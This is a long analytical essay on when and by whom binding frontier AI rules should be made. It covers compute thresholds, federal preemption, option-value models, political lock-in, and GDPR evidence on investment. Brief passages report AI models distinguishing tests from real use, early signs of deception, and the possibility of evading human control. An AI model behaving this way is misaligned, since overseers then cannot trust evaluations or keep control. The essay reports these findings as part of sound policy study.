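# Uncoordinated and premature binding rules for frontier AI: their political, financial and social costs, and the case for coordination

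## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models write text and software and carry out long tasks, and only a handful of companies can afford to build them. Governments in Europe, Asia and North America have started to pass laws about them. Much of the argument over those laws, even among people who accept the need for some rules, is about when to make rules binding and who should write them: a single American state, a national government, the European Union, or several governments together.

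The case against early and separate rules is that they impose costs which later or joint rules would avoid. A legislature that regulates a technology before anyone understands it will probably target the wrong thing, and the mistake will remain in the statute as the technology changes. If twenty legislatures write rules separately, a company has to meet twenty sets of requirements for the same concern, which hurts small companies most. The International Center for Law & Economics paper *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* makes both objections, blaming "premature and inconsistent state laws" for compliance costs, legal uncertainty and barriers to entry. But a person can accept one objection without the other. Fritz and Giardini, who run a Swiss-based tracker of digital rules, counted over 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers in one year, and still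 concluded that the problem was poor coordination, not pace. Someone who agrees with them could support strict rules immediately, as long as governments align them.

Opponents reply that waiting also carries risks and that joint rules may never arrive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold some of the missing evidence, and waiting will not bring it out. That is one reason why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of common ground among AI researchers, favours reporting by frontier developers. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, defends separate state laws as experiments from which Congress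 can learn. A commentary from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, grants that Europe regulates "too much, too soon" but sees a benefit in having different rules, because American companies that find cheap ways to meet Europe's standards may bring those methods home.

### Frontier AI and compute thresholds

A white paper of July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), did much to establish the phrase "frontier AI" in policy. Its 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. It proposes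 a process for writing safety standards, a requirement that companies register and report so that regulators can see what they are building, and enforcement powers that might include licences for releasing or even developing a model. It treats licences as justified only for the riskiest activities, and says that imposing them on the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

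The same paper contains much of the case against its own proposal. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that any cost on developers slows innovation, all else equal, and that companies might move to places with lighter rules. They also listed the risks of concentrating power in the licensed companies, abuse by governments, and regulatory capture, in which the industry comes to steer its own regulator. They partly answered the concern about relocation by suggesting that rules apply to the models people in a jurisdiction can use, since few customers would move abroad to use a different one. They only "tentatively" believed that targeted rules could support innovation.

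Their definition depends on what a model *could* do, which is hard to judge before the model exists. Lawmakers have therefore used compute thresholds, which impose duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. This is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one step of arithmetic. Anderljung and colleagues discussed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A compute threshold is simple and objective, a company can check it before training starts, and anyone able to pay for that much computing can probably pay to comply. The EU set its threshold ten times lower. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have the "high impact capabilities" that bring extra duties. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would fall above the EU threshold but below the one Anderljung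 and colleagues discussed.

Compute thresholds go out of date quickly. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in an article also called *Frontier AI Regulation*, cited an estimate that the compute behind notable systems was growing 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, training runs grow tenfold, the gap between the two thresholds, in about nineteen months. Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because models below a threshold become more capable each year. Developers also now get more of their improvement from work done after initial training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anderljung and Korinek called compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The Commission has a duty to update the EU's threshold when necessary, which helps if it acts fast enough. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024,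 would have had difficulty identifying frontier models within a year.

Laws on everyday uses of AI differ from frontier laws in what they cover. The EU defines "high-risk systems" by their use, such as hiring or credit, so even a modest program that sorts job applications can be one. Evidence that a hiring law was expensive is therefore weak evidence about a law on frontier models, and vice versa. Frontier laws also differ from one another. The California Legislature wrote its own definitions in *California SB 53* (2025), which separates "frontier developers" from "large frontier developers", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American and foreign frontier rules up to June 2026 and finds that they agree on the broad outline but not on definitions and scope.

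### Binding rules, voluntary rules and preemption

A binding rule is a legal duty backed by penalties, unlike a voluntary commitment, which a company can abandon without breaking the law. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most regulators issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding law. Companies' usual voluntary instrument is the safety framework, which describes the severe risks a developer tests for and how it will respond. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while a few jurisdictions were starting to make such practices legal requirements. Voluntary and binding rules can overlap. Signing the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the Institute for Law & AI notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that companies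 can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the binding AI Act.

In the United States, there is also the question of whether federal law should displace state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so it can override state law, which is called preemption. A federal *floor* sets a minimum and lets states go further, as the health-privacy law HIPAA does (Duke University, *Understanding Federal Preemption*, 2022). A federal *ceiling* bars states from going further. Federal law on pesticide labels is a ceiling, so a state cannot, for example, require the word "poison" in red letters (ChangeLab Solutions). Both are national standards, but under a floor companies still face different rules in states that choose to exceed it. President Trump was in effect asking for a ceiling in November 2025 when he demanded one federal standard instead of a "patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes"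 (quoted in a Washington Legal Foundation commentary, WLF 2026).

### Three senses of "premature"

Legislators can adopt a rule before they know which harms are likely or which measures reduce them. Anderljung and colleagues feared "ossification", in which early guesses become fixed in law. Tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world, so a law that made release depend on a test score would rely on a poor measure.

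A rule can also come before the technical standards. Legislators may know they want a "robust" system, for instance, before anyone has written down what a company must measure to show that it has one. A rule can also come before a competent regulator, when the office that receives the companies' reports has too few people able to understand them. Anderljung and colleagues warned that thin expertise weakens enforcement and makes regulatory capture more likely.

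The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, acknowledges both of these last points. It says that late standards and late national arrangements for oversight made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Those standards were for high-risk systems, so this is good evidence about the order in which to do things but only indirect evidence about frontier models.

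Delaying a law does not solve all three problems. Economists call the gain from deciding later with better knowledge the option value of waiting, but a government that delays a law for two years and hires nobody will still have a weak regulator at the end. If a standard is missing, the remedy is a later start date or guidance in the meantime. If evidence is missing, a reporting duty may be the quickest way to get it, so the lack of evidence is a weak reason to call that duty premature. It can still be premature if the regulator has no staff to read the reports.

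### Duplicate, stricter and contradictory duties

Suppose a company sells one chatbot, with the same settings for every customer, in countries A and B. Both countries require a report of any serious accident within three days, each on its own form. These are duplicate duties, and the company must file twice. If B instead requires the report within one day, B's duty is stricter, but the company can meet both laws by reporting everywhere within a day. If A orders the company to keep all of the chatbot's conversations for a year and B orders it to delete them within a month, the duties are contradictory. The company cannot obey both with one setting, so it must build two versions or leave one of the countries.

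American courts call this situation impossibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) gives the Supreme Court's example of a federal law that bans avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law that bans those with less than 8%. No seller could obey both, so the federal law would override the state law. The Court has also rejected the argument that a company can comply with both laws by no longer selling its product. When the laws of two countries conflict, there is no higher law of this kind, so the company has to decide for itself how to respond.

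AI rules contradict each other less often than the word "patchwork" suggests. *SCITUS* (2026), a study of AI requirements in Canada, found that they mostly add to one another, with some conflicts, and recommends that organisations adopt controls that satisfy every requirement that might apply. Fritz and Giardini went through 11 national rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and coded 70 requirements. On fairness, China and the EU both require non-discrimination and data protection. China also requires content moderation and the EU also requires human oversight, but one company could do all of this. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) judged the threat of conflicting US state laws on model development "plausible, but unrealized" as of September 2025.

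*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) is more pessimistic and names incompatible risk categories and competing standards as the main obstacles. Yet if one jurisdiction classes a system as high-risk and another does not, the first usually just requires more work, so the rules differ in strictness but do not contradict each other. The paper also makes a more serious claim, that Chinese and European priorities produce requirements no technical standard can reconcile. Supporting it would need examples of specific duties that conflict.

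Rules that a company can meet may still be expensive or self-defeating. Fritz and Giardini point out that after an accident, filling in forms for several governments takes staff away from fixing the fault. They also warn that companies will abandon whole markets, and cite Meta's delay of AI tools in the EU, OpenAI's exit from China and Apple's decisions to hold products back. These cases are weaker evidence for coordination than they seem, because Apple's European decision, by Fritz and Giardini's own account, concerned antitrust law, and a single strict regime can drive a company away even if no other regime conflicts with it.

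### Political, financial and social costs

Political costs fall on governments and on their later policies. When a law fails publicly, its sponsors lose trust, a backlash follows, and the legislature may not be ready to act again. Doing nothing can also provoke a backlash. Anderljung and colleagues counted backlash after unchecked harms among the things that slow innovation.

Financial costs include what companies spend on compliance, the investment that goes elsewhere, and what the public pays for enforcement. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, separates the short-run costs of regulation, which are administration and lost output, from the long-run loss of products that are never developed. The long-run loss could be the largest, but it is the hardest to check because nobody can count products that do not exist. Who pays depends on the rule. Anderljung and Korinek expected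 frontier models to cost hundreds of millions of dollars in computing alone, so a rule covering only those models would spare most companies, although they conceded that it might leave the market for such models more concentrated.

Social costs affect people who never deal with a regulator. A useful medical tool may arrive late, or in one country but not its neighbour. Rules are only one cause of unequal access, and probably not the main one. The *Singapore Consensus* cites an estimate that 3.7 billion people do not use the internet. False reassurance is another social cost. Anderljung and colleagues noted that a shallow audit can make an unsafe model look safe. Fritz and Giardini see a similar danger in labelling rules, because people who are used to seeing AI disclosed in some settings may wrongly assume that anything without a label came from a human.

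### What "human-centric" settles

Official texts often describe their aim as "human-centric" AI, meaning broadly that the rules should serve human welfare, rights and control. Article 1 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists the promotion of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its aims, along with a better-functioning internal market and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. These aims can conflict, and the term "human-centric" does not rank them. The same institutions' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also uses the phrase in its opening, softened a duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI and added a ban on AI systems for making intimate images of people without their consent. A supporter of licensing can call a licence human-centric because it protects people from a dangerous model,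 while an opponent can say the same of early access to a model that helps doctors. Choosing between them requires knowing how likely the harm is, how large the benefit is, and who would experience each.

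## The case for waiting and the case against it

A legislature that does not know how dangerous a technology is can regulate it at once or decide later. People who favour deciding later often begin with the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than law. The EU's AI Act is a clear example. Bryan and Teodoridis point out in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (2024) that the first proposal, in 2021, ran to over 100 pages without using the words "large language model", "transformer" or "generative". Legislators added provisions on general-purpose models late in the process. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that the later shift towards improving models after their initial training made the Act's training thresholds and pre-release duties "onerous and confusing".

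California nearly had the same problem with SB 1047, a vetoed bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1, which was then state of the art. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, use this to show how quickly a number in a statute can become outdated. The comparison somewhat overstates their point because the final run is only part of a model's cost, but a legislature would still have needed a new bill to change the number.

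The pacing problem has been used to argue both for waiting and for acting now. Rinehart (2025), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, concludes in *The Value of Waiting* that the best response to a widening gap between technology and law is often to wait. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should start preparing immediately, because institutions habitually underestimate exponential growth. Their example is the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that solar power would level off, even though the industry kept growing by about 25% a year.

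Half a century ago, David Collingridge described what is now called Collingridge's dilemma. Early in a technology's life it is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become slow and expensive. An essay in Just Security recounts his answer, which was to spend less effort on predicting harms and more on keeping decisions flexible or reversible. This is good advice both for those writing a rule and for those deciding not to write one, since a technology can become as hard to undo as a law.

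### Opportunity cost

In a Cato Institute paper, Joshua Levine argues against early rules because of the economic gains they would prevent. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so a rule that slows it also slows drug development, manufacturing and anything else that uses it. Levine cites projections by Goldman Sachs and other financial institutions that AI could raise global GDP by 2–10% within a few years. If the true figure is anywhere in that range, a rule that held back all of AI for a year would be extremely expensive.

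As evidence that regulation has such effects, Levine compares the United States with Europe. The seven largest American technology companies are together worth 20 times as much as the seven largest European ones, and American startups received 165% more venture capital in 2023. Levine calls European regulation, including the data protection law and the AI Act, "a key culprit". But several of the American companies were dominant before either law existed, and the gap could have many causes, so these figures cannot show how much of it comes from regulation.

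The opportunity cost also depends on what a rule delays. Levine's argument is strongest against laws that require official approval whenever a company alters a model or uses it for a new task, and much weaker against a law that makes a few large companies publish their safety plans. Having no rules can have an opportunity cost too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and hinder adoption.

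### Waiting as an option

In finance, an option is a right to do something later without an obligation to do it. A real option applies the same idea to practical decisions, such as whether to build a factory. A company that can wait to build until it knows the demand has something valuable, which it gives up by building today. Rinehart argues that regulators also hold a real option. If they regulate now, they lose the chance to regulate later with better information, and they should count that loss against the rule.

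An example shows when this is a good reason to wait. Suppose there are two periods, and a rule costs society 10 in each period and prevents all harm. The technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and everyone learns whether it is after the first period. Let *h* be the harm a dangerous technology would do in the first period without a rule. If the technology proves dangerous, a rule in the second period is worth its cost.

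An irrevocable rule adopted now costs 20. A rule that the legislature can repeal freely costs 10 in the first period and another 10 only if the technology is dangerous, so its average cost is 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12. If the legislature waits, it risks the first-period harm, *h*, and pays for a rule only if the technology turns out to be dangerous, so the average cost is 0.2 × *h* + 2. Waiting is cheaper than the irrevocable rule when *h* is below 90, but cheaper than the repealable rule only when *h* is below 50. If *h* is 70, the legislature should wait if the rule would be irrevocable, but adopt it now if it can be repealed later.

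In practice most rules lie between these extremes. Officials who enforce a rule, and companies that have already paid to comply with it, may defend it after it has stopped being useful. If attempts to repeal an unnecessary rule succeed half the time, the early rule costs 16 on average, and waiting is better up to *h* = 70. A lack of coordination can make a premature rule more expensive even when the rules are identical. Suppose two states have the same rule and each has an even, independent chance of repealing it. A company that sells one product in both states is free of the rule only if both repeal it, which happens one time in four. Even if complying with the second copy costs nothing extra, the average cost of the early rule rises to 18, and waiting is better up to *h* = 80.

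Irreversible harm weakens the case for waiting. Suppose a dangerous technology, once people are using it, does the same harm in the second period as in the first, whatever the legislature does. The loss from waiting is then 0.2 × 2*h*, or 0.4*h*, and waiting beats the repealable rule only when *h* is below 30.

Learning may also depend on people using the technology. If so, a legislature that keeps it off the market with a strict rule learns nothing in the first period. If the possible harm is the same in both periods and *h* is above 50, the legislature will keep the rule to be safe, for a total loss of 20. Being able to repeal the rule has no value, because the legislature never learns that it should. Waiting is then better up to *h* = 90.

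Rinehart would add that *h* is lower than people suppose because many laws already apply to AI. Rinehart counts more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents at the US federal level alone, on top of consumer protection, product recalls and discrimination cases. This argument is persuasive for everyday uses of AI but less so for frontier models, where the worst harms could be too large to put right afterwards. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They write that releasing a similarly capable model to the public without warning would probably have been legal.

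Rinehart concedes that waiting has another cost. While regulators keep the option to act later, companies don't know what the law will be, and some would prefer a clear rule now. That option may also not exist. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, repeats a caution from the management literature that a postponed decision is a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit to the losses in the meantime, and a meaningful decision left to make. A legislature that cannot resist the industry is delaying without holding a real option.

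### What the economic models recommend

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how fast a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". The damage is proportional to how advanced the technology is by then, and some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers people's estimate of the chance that one is coming.

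The best course in this model is to adopt the new technology gradually, starting where the damage would be smallest, and to speed up once a disaster looks improbable. For illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set the chance of a disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and leaves half of the adopting sectors unable to switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. One reason adoption is so slow is that twenty years without a disaster would lower its estimated probability only from 20% to about 8%.

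A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly if its damage is larger than its output, because the damage grows with the technology. Damage that grows at a rate *g*, discounted at a rate *ρ*, has a present value of 1/(*ρ* − *g*) for each unit of yearly damage today. With the 4% discount rate that Acemoglu and Lensman use, this is about 71 when the technology grows by 2.6% a year and 500 when it grows by 3.8%. Most of the benefits also lie in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of them. The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on a growth rate just below the discount rate. Where damage is small, a faster-growing technology should spread faster.

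Private companies adopt too quickly in the model because they bear only part of the damage. The ideal correction is a tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its companies ignore:

*tax* = *μλη*(*δ* − *γ*)*Q* / (*ρ* − *g*)

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it arrives if one is coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. *Q* is the quality of the technology, and *δ* − *γ* is the gap between the damage to society and the damage to the company. Few governments could estimate all this for every sector. A uniform tax is easier, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt, which matters when the most harmful uses are also profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman give disinformation on social media as an example. They prove that a suitable temporary ban on the most dangerous sectors, with free choice in the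 rest, is better than no regulation.

Their model does find value in waiting, but the value comes from delaying adoption of the technology. Keeping an option open is worthwhile when the alternative is hard to undo, and in the model that alternative is adoption. Anyone who uses option value to argue against early rules therefore has to show that a bad rule would be harder to reverse than a bad deployment. The model's restrictions apply to particular uses, however, so it supports something like the EU's high-risk rules more directly than it supports duties on companies that train frontier models.

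The model's weakest assumption is that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely the technology spreads. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach more or might itself raise the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. In their model nobody can scale a technology back down, and the company knows at least as much as the regulator but cares less about harm to others, or gains more from success. They prove that the public gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on how far the technology may grow in each period that the regulator revises as information comes in. A company that grows more slowly than the cap keeps open its option to stop, which also benefits the public. Under this policy the regulator never has a reason to abandon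 it halfway, whereas it might under other policies with an equally good guarantee.

An adaptive speed limit is an early, binding rule, but it is very different from a permanent statute. The regulator would have to measure the scale of a technology, understand the news about it and change the cap quickly. Existing compute thresholds measure scale crudely, and they trigger duties without limiting growth. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) models a regulator who does not know how a company will learn. It recommends a more familiar instrument, a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experimentation. This is much like a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under supervision.

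### A regulator's power to act later

All of these models leave out politics, and politics may decide whether waiting is possible. Callander's *Regulating AI* (2025), a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes regulation as a race. If people learn about a technology mainly by using it, the industry has to grow before a policymaker knows what to do. As it grows, it gains jobs, money, public sympathy and a presence in important electoral districts, all of which it can use to block the policymaker. The policymaker may therefore learn the right rule too late to pass it.

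Callander argues this without a mathematical model, and the main example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. To add this effect to the two-period example, suppose that if the technology is dangerous, the industry has an even chance of blocking a rule in the second period, in which case the harm *h* happens again. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.3*h* + 1, and waiting is better than a repealable early rule only when *h* is below about 37, instead of 50.

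But the same political power can distort an early rule. Callander warns that the first companies in a market will lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach, and that later companies will copy that approach for fear of being regulated out of the market. An early, detailed standard would give the first companies the advantage they seek. Callander's remedies, which are mostly institutional, are to give one agency, preferably a new one, clear authority before the industry is strong, and to keep the parts of the industry with the most money separate from the parts with the most jobs. Callander suggests that American finance might look different if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the malpractice of the 2000s. A single agency also helps with coordination, because companies and activists can shop for the friendliest agency where several overlap.

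### Innovation and the nuclear precedent

Bryan and Teodoridis worry that regulation can cause a different kind of lock-in by cutting off research that would have solved the problem. Markets already produce too little innovation, because others copy and build on inventions and inventors capture only part of their value. A strict rule reduces innovation further and may steer it in the wrong direction. Their example is nuclear power. In the 1950s researchers were working on dozens of reactor designs. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors came to dominate the world, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either safety or efficiency. Engineers are only now returning to alternatives such as molten salt reactors.

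Bryan and Teodoridis fear that a limit on the size of AI models would block larger ones that are easier to understand and control. In 2024 they saw growing evidence that more complex models might be easier to understand and control. Later evidence is less encouraging, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. But rules could still block safer technology, and this is a stronger objection to rules that prescribe a technical method than to rules that set a goal.

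Bryan and Teodoridis prefer liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes, and would restrict AI in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable. The great advantage of liability is that the regulator does not have to predict anything. It works poorly when the harm exceeds what a company could pay, or when nobody can trace it to a particular model. Nuclear power is an awkward precedent for relying on liability because, as they mention, the American government subsidised the industry's liability insurance. They also accept that companies racing to market will neglect risks they do not have to pay for. Their disagreement with supporters of frontier laws is about which catastrophic harms are specific and foreseeable enough to justify acting in advance.

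### Warnings that do not come true

Leicht thinks early frontier rules can be a mistake even for people who are right about the danger. To win support for a strict law, its advocates have to describe a disaster vividly. They may say that it is only possible, but after hurried meetings and press coverage, people remember the disaster and forget the caveats. When the disaster does not happen, they discount the next warning. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, says this happened with AI and biological weapons. Some officials came to think the risk was more urgent than the evidence later supported, and the advocates lost credibility.

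Early rules also impose burdens before they bring benefits. Companies have to do the paperwork at once, while a law against future disasters improves nobody's life in the near term, and even if it works, voters see only that nothing happened. Meanwhile, its opponents have organised. Leicht observes that critics of SB 1047 kept opposing it even after its sponsors made substantial concessions, and expects them to mobilise faster next time. Leicht would have used the period after ChatGPT's release to build and fund government AI safety institutes, which attract less opposition and can speak with authority when a danger becomes concrete.

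The biological example looks different two years later. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, says in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that some concerns "were only theoretical until this year" and that there is now empirical evidence for some of them, including early signs of deception. The early warnings may therefore have been neither false nor useless. But Leicht's claim is about what politicians remember, and those who felt misled in 2024 may not revisit the question in 2026.

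Leicht acknowledges that the argument depends on AI becoming dangerous fairly smoothly, with medium-sized accidents that alert people before the large ones. If capabilities jump, there may be no second chance to legislate. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht later concedes that evidence from jobs, growth or actual harm may arrive too late to act on, and opposes a moratorium on state AI laws partly for that reason. Institutions are vulnerable to politics too. By Leicht's own account, the US AI Safety Institute was in danger in 2024 because of its association with a contentious executive order.

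### Who holds the most powerful models

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), a critique of the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, makes the most alarming case against strict frontier rules. Howard, an AI researcher at fast.ai, argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A law that demands such a guarantee therefore forces companies to keep the model to themselves and offer the public a restricted service. Only the companies and their governments then have full access. If AI becomes very powerful, so do they, perhaps more powerful than any state, and society may be unable to reverse this by voting. Howard thinks the rules would be merely unnecessary if AI's progress stalls and most dangerous if AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing expect.

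Howard would regulate risky uses instead, and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Openly available models would let many more people find faults and build defences. This approach is attractive partly because it leaves later choices open. A licensing board, by contrast, would decide who may build the most powerful technology and would be an obvious target for regulatory capture.

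Howard's argument is weak where it claims that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Howard also says that models are easy to copy and that blackmailers, bribers and thieves will try to obtain them. If so, a company that builds a dangerous model and guards it badly has put other people at risk before anyone uses it, and a rule about use would come too late. Openness is also hard to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall a model once they have released its weights (the numbers that make it work), and that users can then remove its safeguards more easily.

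Howard lists several forces that produce concentration even without a law, including the cost of training, Google's store of data and the use of good models to build better ones. Licensing would add to these forces. A duty to publish a safety framework or protect whistleblowers would add very little, and might let outsiders see some of what the few companies are doing. The objection is therefore serious against licensing and bans on open models but weak against transparency laws. Howard's assurance that "we have time" is less convincing now. It rested partly on an estimate that transformative general AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. By 2026, Winter and Bullock treated transformative AI within ten years as a real possibility, and noted that engineers at some frontier companies said AI wrote most of the code for its successors.

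### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, but makes no recommendation on it. The simple two-period example assumes that everyone learns the truth after one period, but real evidence about frontier AI arrives more slowly and is messier. Researchers need time to collect it, and the models change in the meantime. In about a year, AI agents went from reliably completing programming tasks that take a person under 10 minutes to completing ones that take about half an hour. As models get better at recognising tests, test results may also become less informative, so a government that waits could know less about the newest models than it once knew about the old ones.

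Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They also argue that industries have used the demand for more evidence to delay regulation before, as the tobacco industry did around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it does not show that every request for evidence is a tactic. Scientists already had strong evidence against cigarettes in 1965, while there is no comparable evidence for some of the worst predictions about AI.

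Casper and colleagues' positive proposal, that governments wanting evidence-based policy should start with rules that produce evidence, is easier to accept. They set out 15 regulatory goals of this kind and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do substantially more. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that when experts disagree about a risk, policymakers should look for ways to speed up research on it.

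Winter and Bullock call their general version of this strategy radical optionality. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well later, through reports from frontier developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, and definitions that an agency can update without a new statute. Recruiting experts and setting up secure channels for information takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will be too late. They consider the burden on companies negligible, and say that one abandoned US proposal would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Preparing the contents would have taken longer than sending the email, but the requirement would still have been much lighter than licensing.

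They are less convincing about money. Because the stakes are so high, they want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation, including on measures with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. That reasoning would justify nearly any measure, so it doesn't help governments choose between them. They also recommend rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model reaching a certain ability. Leicht doubts that these would work. A vague trigger leaves companies uncertain, and a precise one gives them a reason to train models to score below it. Politicians also get little credit for passing a law that has no immediate effect.

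The two-period example shows roughly when preparation is enough. Suppose the same harm *h* threatens in both periods and a government learns nothing unless it requires reports, which cost 1 and prevent no harm by themselves. If *h* is below 50, a government that waits will still not think a rule worthwhile in the second period, so its expected loss is 0.4*h*. With reports, the total is 1 + 0.2*h* + 2. A repealable full rule that yields the same information costs 12. Reporting has the lowest total of the three when *h* is between 15 and 45. Above 45, the full rule's total is lower, because reports don't prevent the harm that happens while the government is reading them. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may no longer be sufficient if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing.

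## European data protection law and Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and Levine partly blamed it for Europe's weaker technology industry. Laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effects over several years, so the GDPR offers some of the best evidence on the costs of a binding technology rule.

The GDPR covers any company that handles personal data in the EU or offers goods or services to people there. The company needs a legal basis for using the data, such as consent. It must keep the data secure, record what it does with them, report breaches, and correct or delete a person's data on request. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher. Many of the duties are vague. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024)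 points out that companies must take "appropriate" measures in light of the technology, the cost and the risk, and must work out for themselves what those measures are.

### Investment in young companies

*Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) uses two databases of venture capital deals from 2014 to 2019 to compare the change in the EU with the change in the United States, a method called difference-in-differences. If both would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opens after the GDPR takes effect is the effect of the GDPR. The trends did look alike before the EU adopted the law in 2016. After it took effect in May 2018, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. A comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar result.

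The fall was largest where investors had most reason to worry about the law. *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports falls of about 31% for companies that rely heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. Jia and colleagues found that deals with foreign investors fell by 22.2%, compared with 12.1% for purely domestic deals, perhaps because local investors knew better how strictly their own regulator would enforce the law.

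The method can exaggerate Europe's loss if investors moved their money to the comparison group. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals, and ten move from Europe to America. Europe has lost ten deals, but the gap between the two is now 20. This may have happened on a small scale, since IAPP's *Academic report*, a news item from an association of privacy professionals, says that investment rose slightly in the United States and elsewhere. It also says that investment in privacy and security startups in Europe rose by 50%.

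The follow-up study *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter design that also compares industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use little. This controls for anything that affected all European startups equally, such as a weak economy. In the data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2%. This result covers only some deals, so it does not replace the 26.1% figure, but it makes it harder to attribute the whole decline to general conditions in Europe.

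The effect on investment was largest in the first six months, and some of it persisted into 2019, when the data end.

### Apps that disappeared

The most disputed estimate comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%.

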